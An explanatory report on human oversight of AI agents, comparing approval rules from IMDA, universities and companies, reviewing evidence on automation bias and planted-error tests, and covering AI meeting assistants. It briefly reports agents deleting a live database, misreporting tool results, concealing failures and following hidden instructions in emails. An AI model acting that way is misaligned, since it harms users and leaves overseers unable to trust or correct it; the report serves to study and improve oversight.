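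Limiting an AI agent's access reduces how much the approver has to catch. IMDA recommends giving an agent only the tools and data the task needs, for a limited time, and never more access than the person authorising it has. In practice, access tends to grow. Wang, Li and Tian (2026), in *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent–Human Interaction Problem*, describe people clicking "always allow" to save time, after which nothing takes the permission away. They attribute a July 2025 incident, in which an AI agent from the coding company Replit deleted a live database, to settings that gave it write access to live systems during development work. Tencent's assistant avoids some of this growth in access by ending permission to edit files with each session, though permission to run a command lasts for the whole project.

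The log should show what the AI agent did, what data it used, what the approver saw, and who approved the action and when. IMDA adds that each AI agent should have its own identity, tied to a person or department, and that the record should show whether it acted independently or for a particular user. Without that, the mail server will record forty emails as sent by the organiser, with no way to tell which ones she wrote.

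Anyone running an AI agent needs to be able to halt it, and the organisation needs a way to take it offline if that person can't. IMDA also recommends denying an action by default when no approver is reachable or no rule covers it. Similarly, GitLab gives the AI agent no tools when its software cannot load the rules.

Finally, someone has to be accountable for the result. IMDA divides responsibility between the leaders who decide what AI agents may do, the teams that build and test them, the security staff and the users. In its case study of the accountancy firm PwC in Singapore, the "use case owner" is accountable for using a report-writing system responsibly and for making sure people oversee it, and specialists check each draft. Other organisations hold the user solely responsible. Gaube and colleagues warn against oversight that gives people responsibility without the power to prevent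 harm. If the organiser answers for every email, she should also control the settings and have time to read the drafts. An internal rule cannot decide who is legally liable.

### The published rules compared

Published rules put the human check in different places, and the workshop shows how much this matters.

Stanford's *Responsible Agentic AI* bases the requirement on the type of action. Staff should require confirmation before an AI agent sends messages, changes permissions, publishes, deletes, deploys code or buys anything. The organiser's AI agent could therefore read and sort the replies, but would have to stop before booking a paid room or emailing anyone. Stanford also recommends a dry run in a test environment where the tool has one, and small batches before larger ones. These steps take little effort and would have helped here. If the AI agent had paused after four of its forty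 emails, the organiser might have noticed the wrong month with only four people misinformed. Stanford doesn't specify whether she must confirm forty emails one by one or can approve them together, only that verification should be "proportional to impact".

University of Vermont's *Agentic AI Guidance*, an early release from August 2026, treats anything an AI agent does as an act of the person who authorised it. If an agent sends the wrong date, the organiser who authorised it has in effect sent it herself. The guidance requires people to review high-impact actions beforehand, including external messages, financial actions and data changes. This list is broader than Stanford's because it includes data changes, such as correcting a spreadsheet. The university's *Agentic AI Dos and Do Nots* goes further and tells staff to review any output that could affect, or is related to, a person. Read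 literally, that includes a seating plan. Staff will probably ignore the rule for seating plans, and may then get used to ignoring it.

Stanford recommends giving the AI agent a separate account where feasible, while Vermont assumes the agent will often use the employee's account and makes the employee responsible. Vermont's approach makes clear who is responsible, but Stanford's makes it easier to find out what happened. An organisation can combine them by giving the agent its own account and naming the person responsible for it.

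The University of Kansas bases its rule on the system in use, and bans AI agents from controlling live sessions in clinical, personnel, finance and research platforms. Staff can easily follow this because they know which system they have open. Units that want to automate official work such as advising, admissions or grading must first go through a documented review by the relevant security, compliance or research office. But the forty emails go out from an ordinary inbox, and Kansas doesn't list any actions there that need confirmation. The organiser has to watch the agent and stop it if it strays, which puts her on the loop.

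The University of Minnesota's vendor review covers both a product and how it is used. A significant change of use triggers a new review, because an AI agent can link itself to new data sources and reach far more than anyone first approved. The security team may advise against using the system. The review can keep an insecure product off campus, but it won't catch a wrong date in an email, because nobody in that process sees the emails.

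The Montana University System's *MUS AI Task Force Recommendations* (2026) proposes a ban on delegating to an AI tool any decision that affects a grade, enrolment or employment status. Unlike an approval point, a ban does not require anyone to set a threshold, but an instructor who accepts every grade the software suggests could still claim that he delegated nothing. The word "solely" in the GDPR causes the same difficulty.

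Convictional's *AI Agent Use Policy* (2025), a two-page company policy, is the strictest about individual actions. It counts any change to a system as autonomous unless the employee explicitly approved that change, and it bars staff from letting AI agents act under their identity without such approval. Another clause bans connecting an AI agent to any channel where it could send messages as the employee. This fits poorly with the approval rule, which would let the organiser approve forty emails one at a time. Under the ban, the AI agent shouldn't have been able to send from her account at all, so she would have to copy each draft into an email herself.

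Some of Convictional's other clauses are worth copying. Staff may not approve actions they don't understand. If an AI agent does something unexpected or harmful, they must stop it, write down what happened and email the compliance address within 24 hours, with no penalty for reporting in good faith. Convictional also forbids giving an AI agent access to passwords and the ability to post to the public internet in the same session, because the agent could then leak the passwords. Its rule on new tools is looser. They need the chief executive's approval, but if that takes more than 24 hours, the employee may experiment anyway. IMDA advises the opposite, which is to deny by default.

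None of the university or company rules calls for checks on the approvers. IMDA recommends tracking how often they reject or change an action and how quickly they respond, since very few rejections or very fast answers may indicate rubber-stamping.

### Approving actions, plans, exceptions or samples

Organisations can ask a person to approve every action, approve the plan before work starts, approve only actions above a risk threshold, or check a sample afterwards.

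Requiring approval for every action is common in current products. Wang and colleagues found approval prompts in 15 of 21 AI agent systems in April 2026, and note that a single request to reorganise some code can trigger dozens of them. People usually criticise these prompts for causing fatigue. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, users of its coding tool approve 97 per cent of permission prompts. Anthropic acknowledges that most of those prompts were probably for safe, routine commands, so the figure can't show how many approvals were careless. Other users stop reviewing actions altogether, and in 80 of the 290 file incidents the user had let the software approve its own actions.

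A careful approver can also miss a problem because, as *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) argues, the information needed to judge an action may lie outside the action itself. Suppose the AI agent asks on Monday to save the attendee list, with dietary and disability requirements, in a workshop folder. On Thursday it asks to share that folder with the caterer. Each request looks reasonable, but approving both would disclose health information to an outside company, and someone who saw only Thursday's request would have no reason to refuse it.

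Approving the plan solves part of this problem, because the reviewer sees the steps together. IMDA suggests letting people edit the plan before it runs, which is more useful than a yes or no. Users seem to engage with plans. Hyrax, reporting on Anthropic's data, gives a rejection rate of 39 per cent for plans, against 3 per cent for individual prompts, though this may be because a plan contains more to disagree with, not because people read it more carefully. Plan approval doesn't cover what happens after the plan changes. The room may be taken, so the AI agent picks one at twice the price, or an email it opens halfway through may contain hidden instructions. The rule therefore has to require new approval when the AI agent departs from the plan, and the software has to be able to detect that.

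A risk threshold requires human approval for only some actions. *A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* (2026) describes a version in which the system first blocks anything on a list of forbidden actions, then allows anything on a list of safe ones, and asks a person about the rest. It classifies actions by whether they can be undone and how much damage a mistake would do. This design misses misclassified actions and harm that builds up from actions below the threshold. With a limit of $100 per purchase, an AI agent can place forty lunch orders at $90 each and spend $3,600 without asking.

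Who writes the rules also matters. Yan had 113 people without a software background supervise a simulated assistant through 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had asked for, such as buying an airport lounge pass or reading private messages. One group decided on every action. Another first set a standing rule of "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four categories, such as spending money. The rule-writers chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, so they still had to make most decisions themselves. They blocked 40 per cent of the excessive actions, compared with 60 per cent in the group that decided on every action.

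The experiment compared whole designs, so it can't isolate the reason for the result, and Yan later recruited extra participants for the rule-writing group alone, which weakens the randomisation. The experiment also tested individuals' rules, not an employer's. Still, the result is a reason for an organisation to make the "allow" and "never" decisions itself instead of leaving each employee to choose "ask" for everything.

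Checking a sample of cases afterwards takes the least time and works when agents run unattended. GitLab (2026) recommends that a person either approve an unattended agent's action beforehand or inspect the audit trail immediately afterwards. Checking a sample can reveal a repeated error, but it doesn't help people whose cases weren't checked, and it comes too late to stop an irreversible action.

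### Three hundred actions a day

Suppose the organiser's office uses AI agents for all its events, and the agents take 300 actions a day in total. If a person spent two minutes reviewing each action, the reviews would take ten hours a day, more than one full-time job.

Yan's participants who approved everything took 142 seconds for 18 decisions, about eight seconds each. At that speed the office would finish its 300 decisions in 40 minutes, but those participants also approved 40 per cent of the actions they should have questioned.

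The alternative is to sort the actions by how easily someone could undo them and how much they affect people. The numbers below are invented for the example.

| | Little effect on people | Substantial effect on people |
|---|---|---|
| **Easy to undo** | 200: sorting mail, drafting replies, holding refundable rooms | 30: moving attendees between sessions or onto a waiting list |
| **Hard to undo** | 50: routine confirmations from a standard template | 20: payments to speakers, refusals of travel grants, messages to everyone |

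At two minutes each, a person needs 200 minutes to approve the 100 actions outside the top-left cell. Checking a random 5 per cent of the other 200 adds ten reviews, or 20 minutes, for a total of 3 hours 40 minutes.

The office could use that time better by putting the 50 routine confirmations into five batches of ten and allowing four minutes for each batch, which cuts 100 minutes to 20. The reviewer could then spend six minutes instead of two on each of the 20 most serious actions, including the grant refusals. The total is still 3 hours 40 minutes (60 minutes for the waiting-list changes, 20 for the batches, 120 for the serious actions and 20 for the sample). Six minutes may still be too short for a refusal that falls under one of the legal tests, in which case a properly trained reviewer should handle it.

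Dayos's three-way split of its IT requests gives a similar result. Applied to 300 actions, it would require 90 approvals, which would take three hours, plus the time staff spent doing 30 jobs themselves.

All of this depends on sorting the actions correctly. Yan also tested software that used an AI model to categorise 120 tools by their consequences, and it failed to stop 14 per cent of the tools that a "never" rule should have blocked. The test deliberately included difficult cases, so an ordinary office might do better. But if 14 of the 100 actions that need approval were put in the unreviewed group, a 5 per cent sample would catch fewer than one of them a day on average. For the most serious actions, it is safer to block the tool itself, so that the AI agent cannot make a payment, for example, however the software classifies it.

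### Whether approval cancels the time saved

People who want fewer approval points argue that an AI agent saves no time if somebody has to check its work, and this is sometimes true. If each of the 300 actions would take a person one minute, doing them by hand takes five hours and approving them all takes ten. The sorted version saves only 1 hour 20 minutes. If each action would take three minutes, the manual work takes 15 hours, so approving everything saves five hours and the sorted version saves 11 hours 20 minutes. These figures leave out the time spent setting up the AI agent and correcting its mistakes.

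Human approval takes review time and can also delay work, because an AI agent that stops at 12.05 may wait until the organiser returns from lunch. Anthropic reports that business customers who let software do the approving submit about 25 per cent more proposed code changes. The figure comes from the vendor, covers customers who chose the feature, and doesn't measure the quality of the changes, but an increase is plausible.

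The reply is that most of the saving comes from dropping approvals that did little good. Software can take over some of the remaining approvals. Anthropic claims that its automated reviewer matched or outperformed manual review on every measure it tested. In Yan's experiment, the group that had an AI model handle routine approvals spent 120 seconds on the task, compared with 142 for the group without it, but blocked 54 per cent of the excessive actions, compared with 60. *How Agents Ask for Permission* (2026) found that commercial products often offer automated review as the only alternative to constant prompts and give users little or no say over its decisions, so an organisation that relies on it should find out how much control it has.

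An organisation should also check its settings. In August 2026 Anthropic made automated review the default on several of its plans, including one for teams, so a team whose written rules require a person to approve each action may have to turn that approval back on. Minnesota's review of product changes, which covers altered security settings, is designed to catch changes like this.

That leaves a small number of actions, such as the 20 in the example, for which two hours of review a day may be worthwhile. The organiser can do a job by hand if carefully reviewing the agent's work would take longer. Vermont tells staff to consider whether an AI agent is the right tool if they can't oversee it effectively.

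## Whether human reviewers catch the errors

All the rules described so far assume that a person in the process will notice mistakes and correct them. Gaube and colleagues offer two standards for judging whether this happens. Error detection requires the reviewer to find faulty outputs and override them. Synergy also requires her to leave sound outputs alone, so that she and the software together do better than either would separately. A reviewer who finds many errors can still leave an organisation with as many as before if she adds enough new ones.

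### Green's critique of oversight rules

In *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, Green (2021) made the first full case against the premise that human reviewers catch an algorithm's errors. He collected 41 laws, bills, guidance papers, manuals and court rulings on how people should oversee government algorithms, such as scores that predict whether police will arrest a defendant again. Twenty of the documents restricted solely automated decisions, fourteen relied on an official's discretion to depart from the output, and seven called for "meaningful" human input. Green compared each approach with research on how people use such tools and concluded that people cannot reliably do what any of the three approaches requires.

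Much of that research concerns automation bias, which takes two forms. In an omission error, a person fails to act because the system raised no alarm. In a commission error, a person follows the system's advice despite contradicting evidence. If the workshop organiser's AI agent reports no clashes and she never opens the calendar, she risks an omission error. If she approves the room it proposes for forty people although the booking page lists thirty seats, she makes a commission error. Experts make these errors too, and according to Green, training reduces automation bias without eliminating it. Police officers in London, for example, judged a face-recognition system's matches to be correct three times as often as they were.

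People also reject good advice. American judges often overrode recommendations to release defendants, which raised detention rates, and they often treated Black defendants more harshly than white defendants with the same score. This undermines the idea that discretion reliably makes outcomes fairer, although any particular override may have been justified, since a judge may know something the score leaves out.

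Green complained that no policy he reviewed defined "meaningful" oversight. Colorado's Act now has a definition, but his objection to the usual elements of such oversight still applies to it. Many officials already had the authority to override algorithms and used it badly. In some experiments, explanations of an algorithm's output led people to trust it more even when it was wrong. Reviewers also find it hard to judge independently of a score because it draws their attention to whatever it measures. In simulated bail and sentencing decisions, judges, law students and lay people who saw a risk score gave risk more weight relative to other considerations.

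Green also argues that a review requirement makes doubtful software look acceptable. In *State v. Loomis* (2016), the Wisconsin Supreme Court let judges consult a commercial risk score called COMPAS when sentencing, as long as they kept their discretion. It upheld Loomis's sentence because the judge would have imposed the same one without the score. Green replies that a score that never changes a sentence is useless, and that the court's reassurance does not cover one that does. He adds that requiring human review shifts blame onto the front-line reviewer. He would instead have agencies publish a justification for each algorithm, including evidence that the proposed human review works, and win public approval before using it.

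Green's argument is stronger against untested review than against review in general. Part of it is that agencies adopt algorithms because they predict better than staff, then ask staff to check them. But a reviewer may have evidence that the software lacks, such as a phone call with an applicant's former manager. Green himself cites a counterexample from Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, where child-welfare staff overrode many of a screening tool's errors. His evidence also predates today's language models.

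### Screening job applicants with biased advice

*No Thoughts Just AI* (Wilson, Sim and colleagues, 2025) is the largest test in hiring of whether human reviewers catch the errors. The researchers recruited 575 people online in the United States and had usable data from 528. Each participant read a job description and five résumés, and had four minutes to choose three candidates for interview. Four candidates were equally qualified, two of them white men and two Black, Asian or Hispanic men, and the fifth was unqualified. Participants did this four times, first without help and then, in random order, with neutral, moderately biased and severely biased AI recommendations. The researchers simulated the AI system to control its bias, and set the moderate level from how real language models ranked similar résumés.

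A participant who chose three of the four qualified men had to choose two from one group and one from the other. The table gives the results for well-paid jobs, such as construction manager and nurse practitioner.

| Recommendations | AI favoured white candidates | Participants favoured white candidates |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 49% |
| Neutral | 50% | 49% |
| Moderate bias towards white candidates | 74% | 75% |
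| Severe bias towards white candidates | 100% | 90% |
| Moderate bias towards non-white candidates | 26% | 25% |
| Severe bias towards non-white candidates | 0% | 9% |

Participants reproduced the AI system's moderate bias almost exactly, whichever group it favoured, and resisted severe bias only slightly. Even those who rated the recommendations as poor were about 45 per cent less likely to favour white candidates for well-paid jobs when the system severely favoured non-white candidates. In an exploratory analysis, previous hiring experience made no clear difference.

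The four candidates were equally good, so following the AI system didn't make any single shortlist worse, and a reviewer short of time might sensibly use its advice to break a tie. The harm arises over many shortlists, when the ties keep breaking the same way. Someone who approves one list at a time may never see that pattern, which is the gap Baum and Laux identified in organisations that have approvers but no overseer. The experiment doesn't test whether people would accept an unqualified candidate on the AI system's recommendation, because the system never recommended one.

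Participants chose the unqualified candidate unprompted in 345 of 2,300 trials (15 per cent). The researchers treated these as failures of attention and excluded them. They also dropped some early trials because of an error in the recommendation rates, which left 1,526 trials. Excluding inattentive answers is normal in an experiment, but inattentive reviewers would still affect an employer's hiring.

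Some participants took an implicit association test, which uses reaction times to measure unconscious associations, before they screened candidates. The University of Washington's press release, *People mirror AI systems' hiring biases, study finds* (2025), reports that this reduced bias by 13 per cent. In the paper, the reduction is only a trend. The order of the tasks interacted significantly with the status of the job, but no direct comparison between groups was significant. An employer shouldn't rely on such a test to make its reviewers independent.

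The press release also cites a survey in which 80 per cent of organisations using AI hiring tools said they don't reject applicants without human review. If so, the arrangement in the experiment is the usual one. Wilson and Caliskan (2025), in *AI's threat to individual autonomy in hiring decisions*, call for impact assessments and for regulation that covers unintentional as well as deliberate harms.

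### Planted errors in permission prompts

Someone supervising an AI agent gets a stream of requests for approval, often while doing something else, whereas a recruiter gets a list and some time to study it. The 97 per cent approval rate for Anthropic's coding tool doesn't measure how well people review these requests, because a perfect reviewer would approve 99 per cent if one in a hundred were dangerous.

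Planting a known error is a better way to measure whether reviewers catch errors. Anthropic had a research vendor hire 1,053 professional testers for a coding task in a test environment. The testers knew they were being evaluated but not on what. Partway through each session, the vendor replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6 per cent) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17 per cent when the command appeared early in a session and about 5 per cent when it appeared after 50 or more prompts. Anthropic's automated check blocked 937 of the same 1,053 commands (89 per cent), regardless of session length.

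The testers stopped only six of the 116 commands that the automated check missed, about 5 per cent, compared with 137 of the 937 that the software also blocked, about 15 per cent. They therefore caught a smaller share of the commands for which a human backstop would have mattered most. Six is a small number, but the result does not support the common assumption that a person will catch whatever the software lets through.

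Yan's participants, who decided on every action, did far better, blocking 60 per cent of the excessive ones. A likely reason is that 7 of the 18 actions they reviewed were excessive, whereas each tester saw a single dangerous command among dozens of ordinary prompts. The two experiments also used different people and tasks, so the comparison is only suggestive. Still, an office whose AI agent usually behaves well is closer to the testers' situation.

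According to Anthropic, 62 per cent of users have at some point bypassed permissions or clicked "don't ask again" for system commands, and a quarter of interactive sessions begin with permission prompts switched off.

Anthropic published these figures to justify making its automated check the default, so it had an interest in the result. The testers were not working on their own projects and had nothing to lose if a command destroyed the files, which probably lowered their catch rate by an unknown amount. The company's figures from real use are weaker evidence, because users had chosen which mode to work in, perhaps according to the kind of work, and an AI model graded the harm. Among sessions that Anthropic's safety systems had flagged, 6.3 per cent of the manually approved ones contained a serious harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly requested, compared with 2.4 per cent of those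 under the automated check.

### Why AI agents are harder to review

Mitchell and colleagues explain why results like these should get worse as AI agents do more. Their position paper applies decades of research on automation to AI agents and includes no experiment of its own.

One argument for requiring someone to follow an AI agent's work as it happens is that a task may take dozens of steps, and an early mistake affects everything after it. The finished product can still look fine. For example, an organiser who reads a well-written confirmation email can't tell from it that the agent misread the month three steps earlier.

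An AI agent's work is difficult to follow because the agent produces its record faster than anyone can read it. The record includes the agent's written reasoning, its plans, the tools it chose and the instructions it passed to them. Parts of the record may also be wrong. AI agents sometimes misreport what a tool returned, give reasons that weren't the real reasons for their actions, or conceal a failure. A reviewer who reads only the summary is relying on the system she is supposed to check. In a study that Mitchell and colleagues cite, experienced developers took similar short cuts by treating an AI agent's plan as a reliable guide to what it would do and assuming that code was correct if it passed its tests.

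The user also has two jobs at once. The organiser is trying to get the workshop arranged while the AI agent keeps interrupting her to ask for permission. Each request calls for slow, careful thought, but most are routine, which encourages quick answers. People don't easily switch between quick answers and careful thought in the middle of a task.

Reviewers can also get worse at catching errors over months. In 1983 the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described an irony of automation: the more a machine does, the less practice its operator gets, so the operator is least prepared when the machine fails. Mitchell and colleagues argue that this now applies to AI agents, and that "oversight degrades the overseer". An organiser who hasn't booked a room herself for two years may forget that the large hall needs a caretaker after six o'clock, and so not notice that the AI agent didn't book one.

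They suggest that the damage could spread back into the software, because developers train and evaluate AI systems partly on users' reactions. If tired users approve whatever reads smoothly, training may favour confident summaries that are easy to skim, which would weaken later reviews further. The mechanism is plausible, but they don't show it happening.

Mitchell and colleagues doubt that people will adapt to AI agents the way they adapted to search engines, whose results they learned to treat with some caution. They argue that a search engine returns a document for the user to judge, while an AI agent asks the user to authorise an action in a plan already under way, and that AI agents are changing too fast for people to catch up. The difference between judging and authorising is real, but the evidence for lasting decline is weaker because it rests partly on users' own accounts and on initial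 findings about essay writing, which is very different from supervising an AI agent at work.

Others expect better explanations and logs to solve the problem. Mitchell and colleagues partly agree, but doubt that tired people will read them, and note that an explanation can be wrong or settle the reviewer's opinion in advance. A clearer log won't help a reviewer who has been approving requests for four hours and needs a break or a colleague to take over.

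A third objection is that human oversight will become unnecessary once AI systems reliably do what people want. Mitchell and colleagues reply that this assumes advances nobody has yet demonstrated, and that safety rules require human oversight now.

### When review removes more errors than it adds

Whether review is worthwhile depends on how many errors the reviewer corrects and how many she introduces. Suppose an AI agent makes 1,000 decisions and gets 50 wrong. A reviewer looks at all of them, corrects 40 per cent of the wrong ones and overturns 2 per cent of the right ones. She fixes 20 errors and leaves 30. She also overturns 19 of the 950 right decisions, so 49 errors remain. At two minutes a decision, the organisation pays for more than 33 hours of work and ends up with one fewer error.

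Right decisions outnumber wrong ones by 19 to 1, so overturning even a small share of them adds many errors. The reviewer left 98 per cent of the right decisions alone and changed 39 decisions in all, a record that might reassure an investigator, but she barely reduced the number of errors. In general, review reduces errors only if the share of wrong decisions a reviewer corrects, divided by the share of right decisions she overturns, exceeds the ratio of right decisions to wrong ones. Here the quotient is 20 and the ratio is 19. If she had corrected 38 per cent of the errors, review would have left their number unchanged.

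The table tries some changes, with the results rounded to whole decisions.

| Arrangement | Errors corrected | Right decisions overturned | Errors left |
|---|---|---|---|
| No review | 0 | 0 | 50 |
| Review as described | 20 | 19 | 49 |
| She corrects 60% of errors | 30 | 19 | 39 |
| She overturns only 0.5% of right decisions | 20 | 5 | 35 |
| Both improvements | 30 | 5 | 25 |
| She reviews only the 200 riskiest decisions, which contain 40 of the errors | 16 | 3 | 37 |
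| A colleague rechecks the 39 decisions she changed | 18 | 4 | 36 |

In the last row, the colleague restores 15 of the 19 right decisions and mistakenly undoes two of the 20 corrections, with only 39 extra reviews. Some American agencies already require a written reason and a supervisor's approval for overriding a risk score, and Green lists this among the practices that researchers should evaluate. But an organisation should apply such a requirement with care, because reviewers may stop disagreeing if they have to justify it every time.

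Reviewing only the riskiest fifth of the decisions removes more errors than reviewing them all, and takes a fifth of the time. If the reviewer spent some of the saved time on those 200 decisions and corrected 60 per cent of the errors in them, 29 errors would remain. The method depends on knowing where the errors are. If they are spread evenly, the 200 decisions contain only ten errors, and the reviewer corrects four but overturns nearly four right decisions, so the total number of errors barely falls.

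The quality of the software matters as much as that of the reviewer. If the software gets 200 of the 1,000 decisions wrong, the same reviewer corrects 80 errors and adds 16, which leaves 136. If the vendor improves it until only ten are wrong, she corrects four and adds about 20, which leaves about 26, compared with ten without her. An organisation that sets up review for a weak system should check after each major upgrade whether review still reduces errors. The reviewer may also get worse if errors become so rare that she stops expecting them.

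The calculation so far counts every error equally, which is often wrong. The organiser usually loses a few minutes if she refuses a harmless request from her AI agent, but she may lose the money if she approves a payment to a fraudster. Suppose that a missed error does ten times as much harm as a mistaken refusal. Without review, the 50 errors do 500 units of harm. With review, the 30 missed errors do 300 and the 19 mistaken refusals do 19, a total of 319, so the original reviewer is now worth having. In hiring, however, the two mistakes may be equally serious, because a reviewer who wrongly turns an acceptance into a rejection does the applicant as much harm as software that wrongly rejects her.

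Organisations rarely know any of these rates. They can estimate the reviewer's catch rate by planting errors, which Mitchell and colleagues call canaries, and her rate of mistaken overrides by having a colleague recheck the decisions she changed. If she catches 20 of 50 planted errors, her true catch rate could be anywhere from about 26 to 54 per cent, a range that includes the example's break-even point of 38 per cent. A test of this size can show that review clearly works or clearly fails, but it can't settle a close case. The planted errors also have to resemble real ones, and somebody has to remove any she misses before they take effect. Mitchell and colleagues warn that this monitoring is a form of workplace surveillance, and that staff may learn to satisfy the measure without reviewing any better.

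### Where review has helped

Findings from hiring research are mixed. *Human, Algorithm, or Both?* (Kaya, 2026) compared lists of candidates from a real recruitment platform. Recruiters who searched the CV database themselves produced lists that were fairer by gender than the AI matching system's, and more deliberation made their lists fairer. The fairest lists came from recruiters who looked at the AI system's suggestions first and then searched for more candidates.

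Kaya works for Jobindex, a recruitment company in Copenhagen, so has a commercial interest in the subject. Fairness by gender is also a narrower test than whether the recruiters found the best people. But the recruiters' task may explain much of the difference from the Washington experiment, whose participants could only choose among five résumés. Kaya's recruiters could look for people the software had left out. This addresses the problem of software rejecting applicants before any person looks at them, and an employer could copy it by having recruiters search the rejected applications as well as read the shortlist.

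Review may also work better if people make a preliminary decision before seeing the machine's answer. Green cites experiments in which prompting people to do this improved the joint result, and Mitchell and colleagues recommend it as a defence against anchoring, the tendency to stick close to the first answer one sees. This seems to conflict with Kaya's finding, since those recruiters saw the suggestions first, but the two approaches may suit different tasks. Judging a particular applicant calls for an independent opinion, whereas somebody looking for additional applicants can start from the software's list. Employers who ask for a preliminary decision can expect complaints, because early evidence suggests that people dislike designs that make them rely less on the machine.

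Choosing what to check can keep reviewers motivated as well as save them time. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (Faas, Kerstan and colleagues, 2025) reports on workshops in which four groups of psychologists and computer scientists had 20 minutes to check an AI system's grading of 82 student answers, or less than 15 seconds per answer. Many participants tried to check every answer and found this ineffective and frustrating. They preferred to learn where the system tended to make mistakes and check there, or to concentrate on borderline grades. They also wanted a clear account of their responsibilities and a chance to compare notes with other reviewers. The workshops recorded participants' opinions but did not measure how many grading errors they caught, so they support targeted checking only indirectly.

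Anthropic reported that its testers missed most dangerous commands, but it still advises users to review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves. This fits the calculation above, because such changes are few enough to read properly and a missed error does far more harm than a delay.

### What the experiments cannot show about workplaces

None of these experiments tested a reviewer who meets a modern legal definition. The Washington participants came close in some respects, since they had the résumés and could choose any candidate. The researchers also allowed about a minute per qualified résumé to match the pace of real screening. But the participants received no training in reviewing AI output and no information about the system's limitations, and Colorado's Act requires both. Green's evidence, which comes mostly from other tasks, gives reason to doubt that training and information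 would have made much difference.

The participants were also new to the job. They didn't have to work with the person they chose, answer to a manager or defend the decision if a rejected applicant sued, so they had less reason to be careful than a recruiter would. In other ways, errors are harder to catch at work. The experiment took about 25 minutes, which is too short for boredom, loss of skill or pressure to clear a backlog to build up. A recruiter who uses the same software every day may learn its weaknesses, or may come to trust it because she seldom hears about the good applicants it rejected. Recruiters could therefore catch more or fewer errors than the participants did.

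Field data would help, but Aylin Caliskan, the Washington study's senior author, says in a University of Washington press release that researchers find it almost impossible to get real hiring data because it is sensitive and raises privacy concerns. An employer has its own data and could run the comparison itself. It could send a random sample of applications to two trained recruiters, show only one of them the software's score, and have a third person, who doesn't know who decided what, settle their disagreements. If the recruiter who saw the score agrees with it much more often than her colleague does, and the third person usually sides with the colleague, the score is making her decisions worse.

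## Sending an AI agent to a meeting

An employer would usually accept a screening decision from any competent recruiter. Meetings are harder to classify, because an organisation may want a record of the discussion, a particular person's answers, or both. Many people now use AI meeting assistants, which join, record, transcribe or summarise meetings. Some are AI agents that, once connected to a user's calendar, can join her video calls, record them and email everyone a summary, whether or not she attends.

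Rules about sending an AI agent to a meeting are recent. Azevedo and Valadez (2025), in *If Ferris Bueller Had a Bot*, searched the websites of 135 universities in March 2024. They found AI policies or guidance at 122, but only eight mentioned AI meeting assistants. Several universities have since published detailed rules, but these often don't distinguish between recording a meeting, summarising it, attending in someone's absence, and speaking or voting for them. For example, Alvernia University's *AI Notetaking* (2026) calls AI notetakers "proxies" for attendees, although the ones it describes only record and summarise.

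### What a human check can repair

Suppose the workshop organiser sits on a committee that meets online every Thursday, and this week she has a dentist's appointment.

If software records the meeting, the host can decide beforehand whether to allow it, ask for everyone's consent, and afterwards limit who sees the file, but can't take back a copy the vendor already holds. Some vendors also train their models on recordings, and one of them, Granola, acknowledges in its privacy policy that it can't extract data from a model after training, according to Barnes & Thornburg's *What the Granola Class Action Means for Companies*.

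A human check helps most with summaries. If an exasperated committee member says "fine, let's hold it in the car park", the software may list the car park as the agreed venue, but anyone who was there can correct that. Harvard University Information Technology's *AI Assistant Guidelines* warn about such errors, including missed sarcasm, and suggest a notice at the top of each summary explaining how to submit corrections. Alvernia goes further, asking the host or a senior attendee to review the notes, the participants to verify them, and the group to formally approve them, as committees do with minutes. But the check depends on the checker's memory. An organiser who missed the meeting can only compare the summary with the recording, and listening to that takes as long as the meeting did.

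When an AI agent attends a meeting in a member's place, she can read its report afterwards, but by then it is too late for her to object to a decision or answer a question that came up. The other members also lose out, because they were talking to a recorder when they expected a colleague, and no later check can undo that.

Letting an AI assistant speak for the organiser is riskier still. Some AI assistants that appear in a meeting's list of participants can answer attendees' questions. A member of UC Riverside's IT staff warns that these answers may be wrong or misleading (quoted in Ghori, 2025, *UCR limits AI bots to comply with security measures*). If an assistant wrongly tells the committee that the venue deposit is refundable, the committee may cancel the booking before the organiser corrects the mistake by email that evening. To approve each answer before the assistant gives it, she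 would have to follow the discussion, so she might as well join the meeting.

An AI agent that passes on a vote the organiser has already decided works like a postal ballot. If the agent instead predicts how she would vote, it makes the choice itself, and her approval afterwards would be a new decision, made after the count. Whether an absent member may vote at all depends on the organisation's own rules and sometimes on company law.

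### The published rules

The University of New Mexico's *AI Meeting Capture* covers meetings other than classes. People may not send an AI assistant to a meeting they aren't attending themselves, and nobody may require them to. Hosts must remove any AI assistant whose user is absent. Only the host, or someone with an authorised disability accommodation, may capture a meeting, which includes recording it, transcribing it and summarising it with AI. The host must check transcripts and summaries for accuracy before sharing them. The university allows capture for documented accommodations, for training that attendees can replay, and when every participant has freely agreed.

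UC San Diego's *Guidelines for Uses of AI Assistants* contain the same two prohibitions for administrative meetings, in almost the same words. San Diego thanks colleagues at New Mexico for their contributions, so the match is weak evidence that universities are adopting this rule independently. Instructors may let students send an AI assistant to class, but nobody may require it.

San Diego also requires a "meaningful opportunity to object", either with advance notice or at the start of the meeting. Participants must be able to object without pressure, coercion, negative consequences or having to leave. Zoom's automatic recording message doesn't qualify, because anyone who objects has to leave the call. If anyone objects, the host may not capture the meeting. Both universities add that refusing to take part in a meeting with AI features should not lead to action against an employee, although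 New Mexico qualifies this with "by itself".

UC Riverside has banned invitees' meeting bots since 10 October 2025. According to Ghori, Zoom now blocks every AI meeting assistant except Zoom AI Companion. Hosts must check the Companion's summaries for accuracy and remove sensitive information before sharing them.

The University of Waterloo's *Meeting Bots & AI Transcription Tools guidelines* tell hosts at the Canadian university to remove a third-party bot immediately, ban it if it rejoins, as some do, and wait until only the intended human participants are present before continuing. The host doesn't need permission from whoever invited the bot.

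Harvard allows AI meeting assistants only if their vendors have signed an agreement with suitable privacy and security protections. Recording may start only when everyone has consented, and the host must not use the assistant if anyone objects. Harvard's IT department announced the rules in February 2025. A spokesperson told The Harvard Crimson that the department had developed them with administrators and the university's Office of General Counsel (*Harvard Prohibits Use of AI Assistants in Virtual Meetings*).

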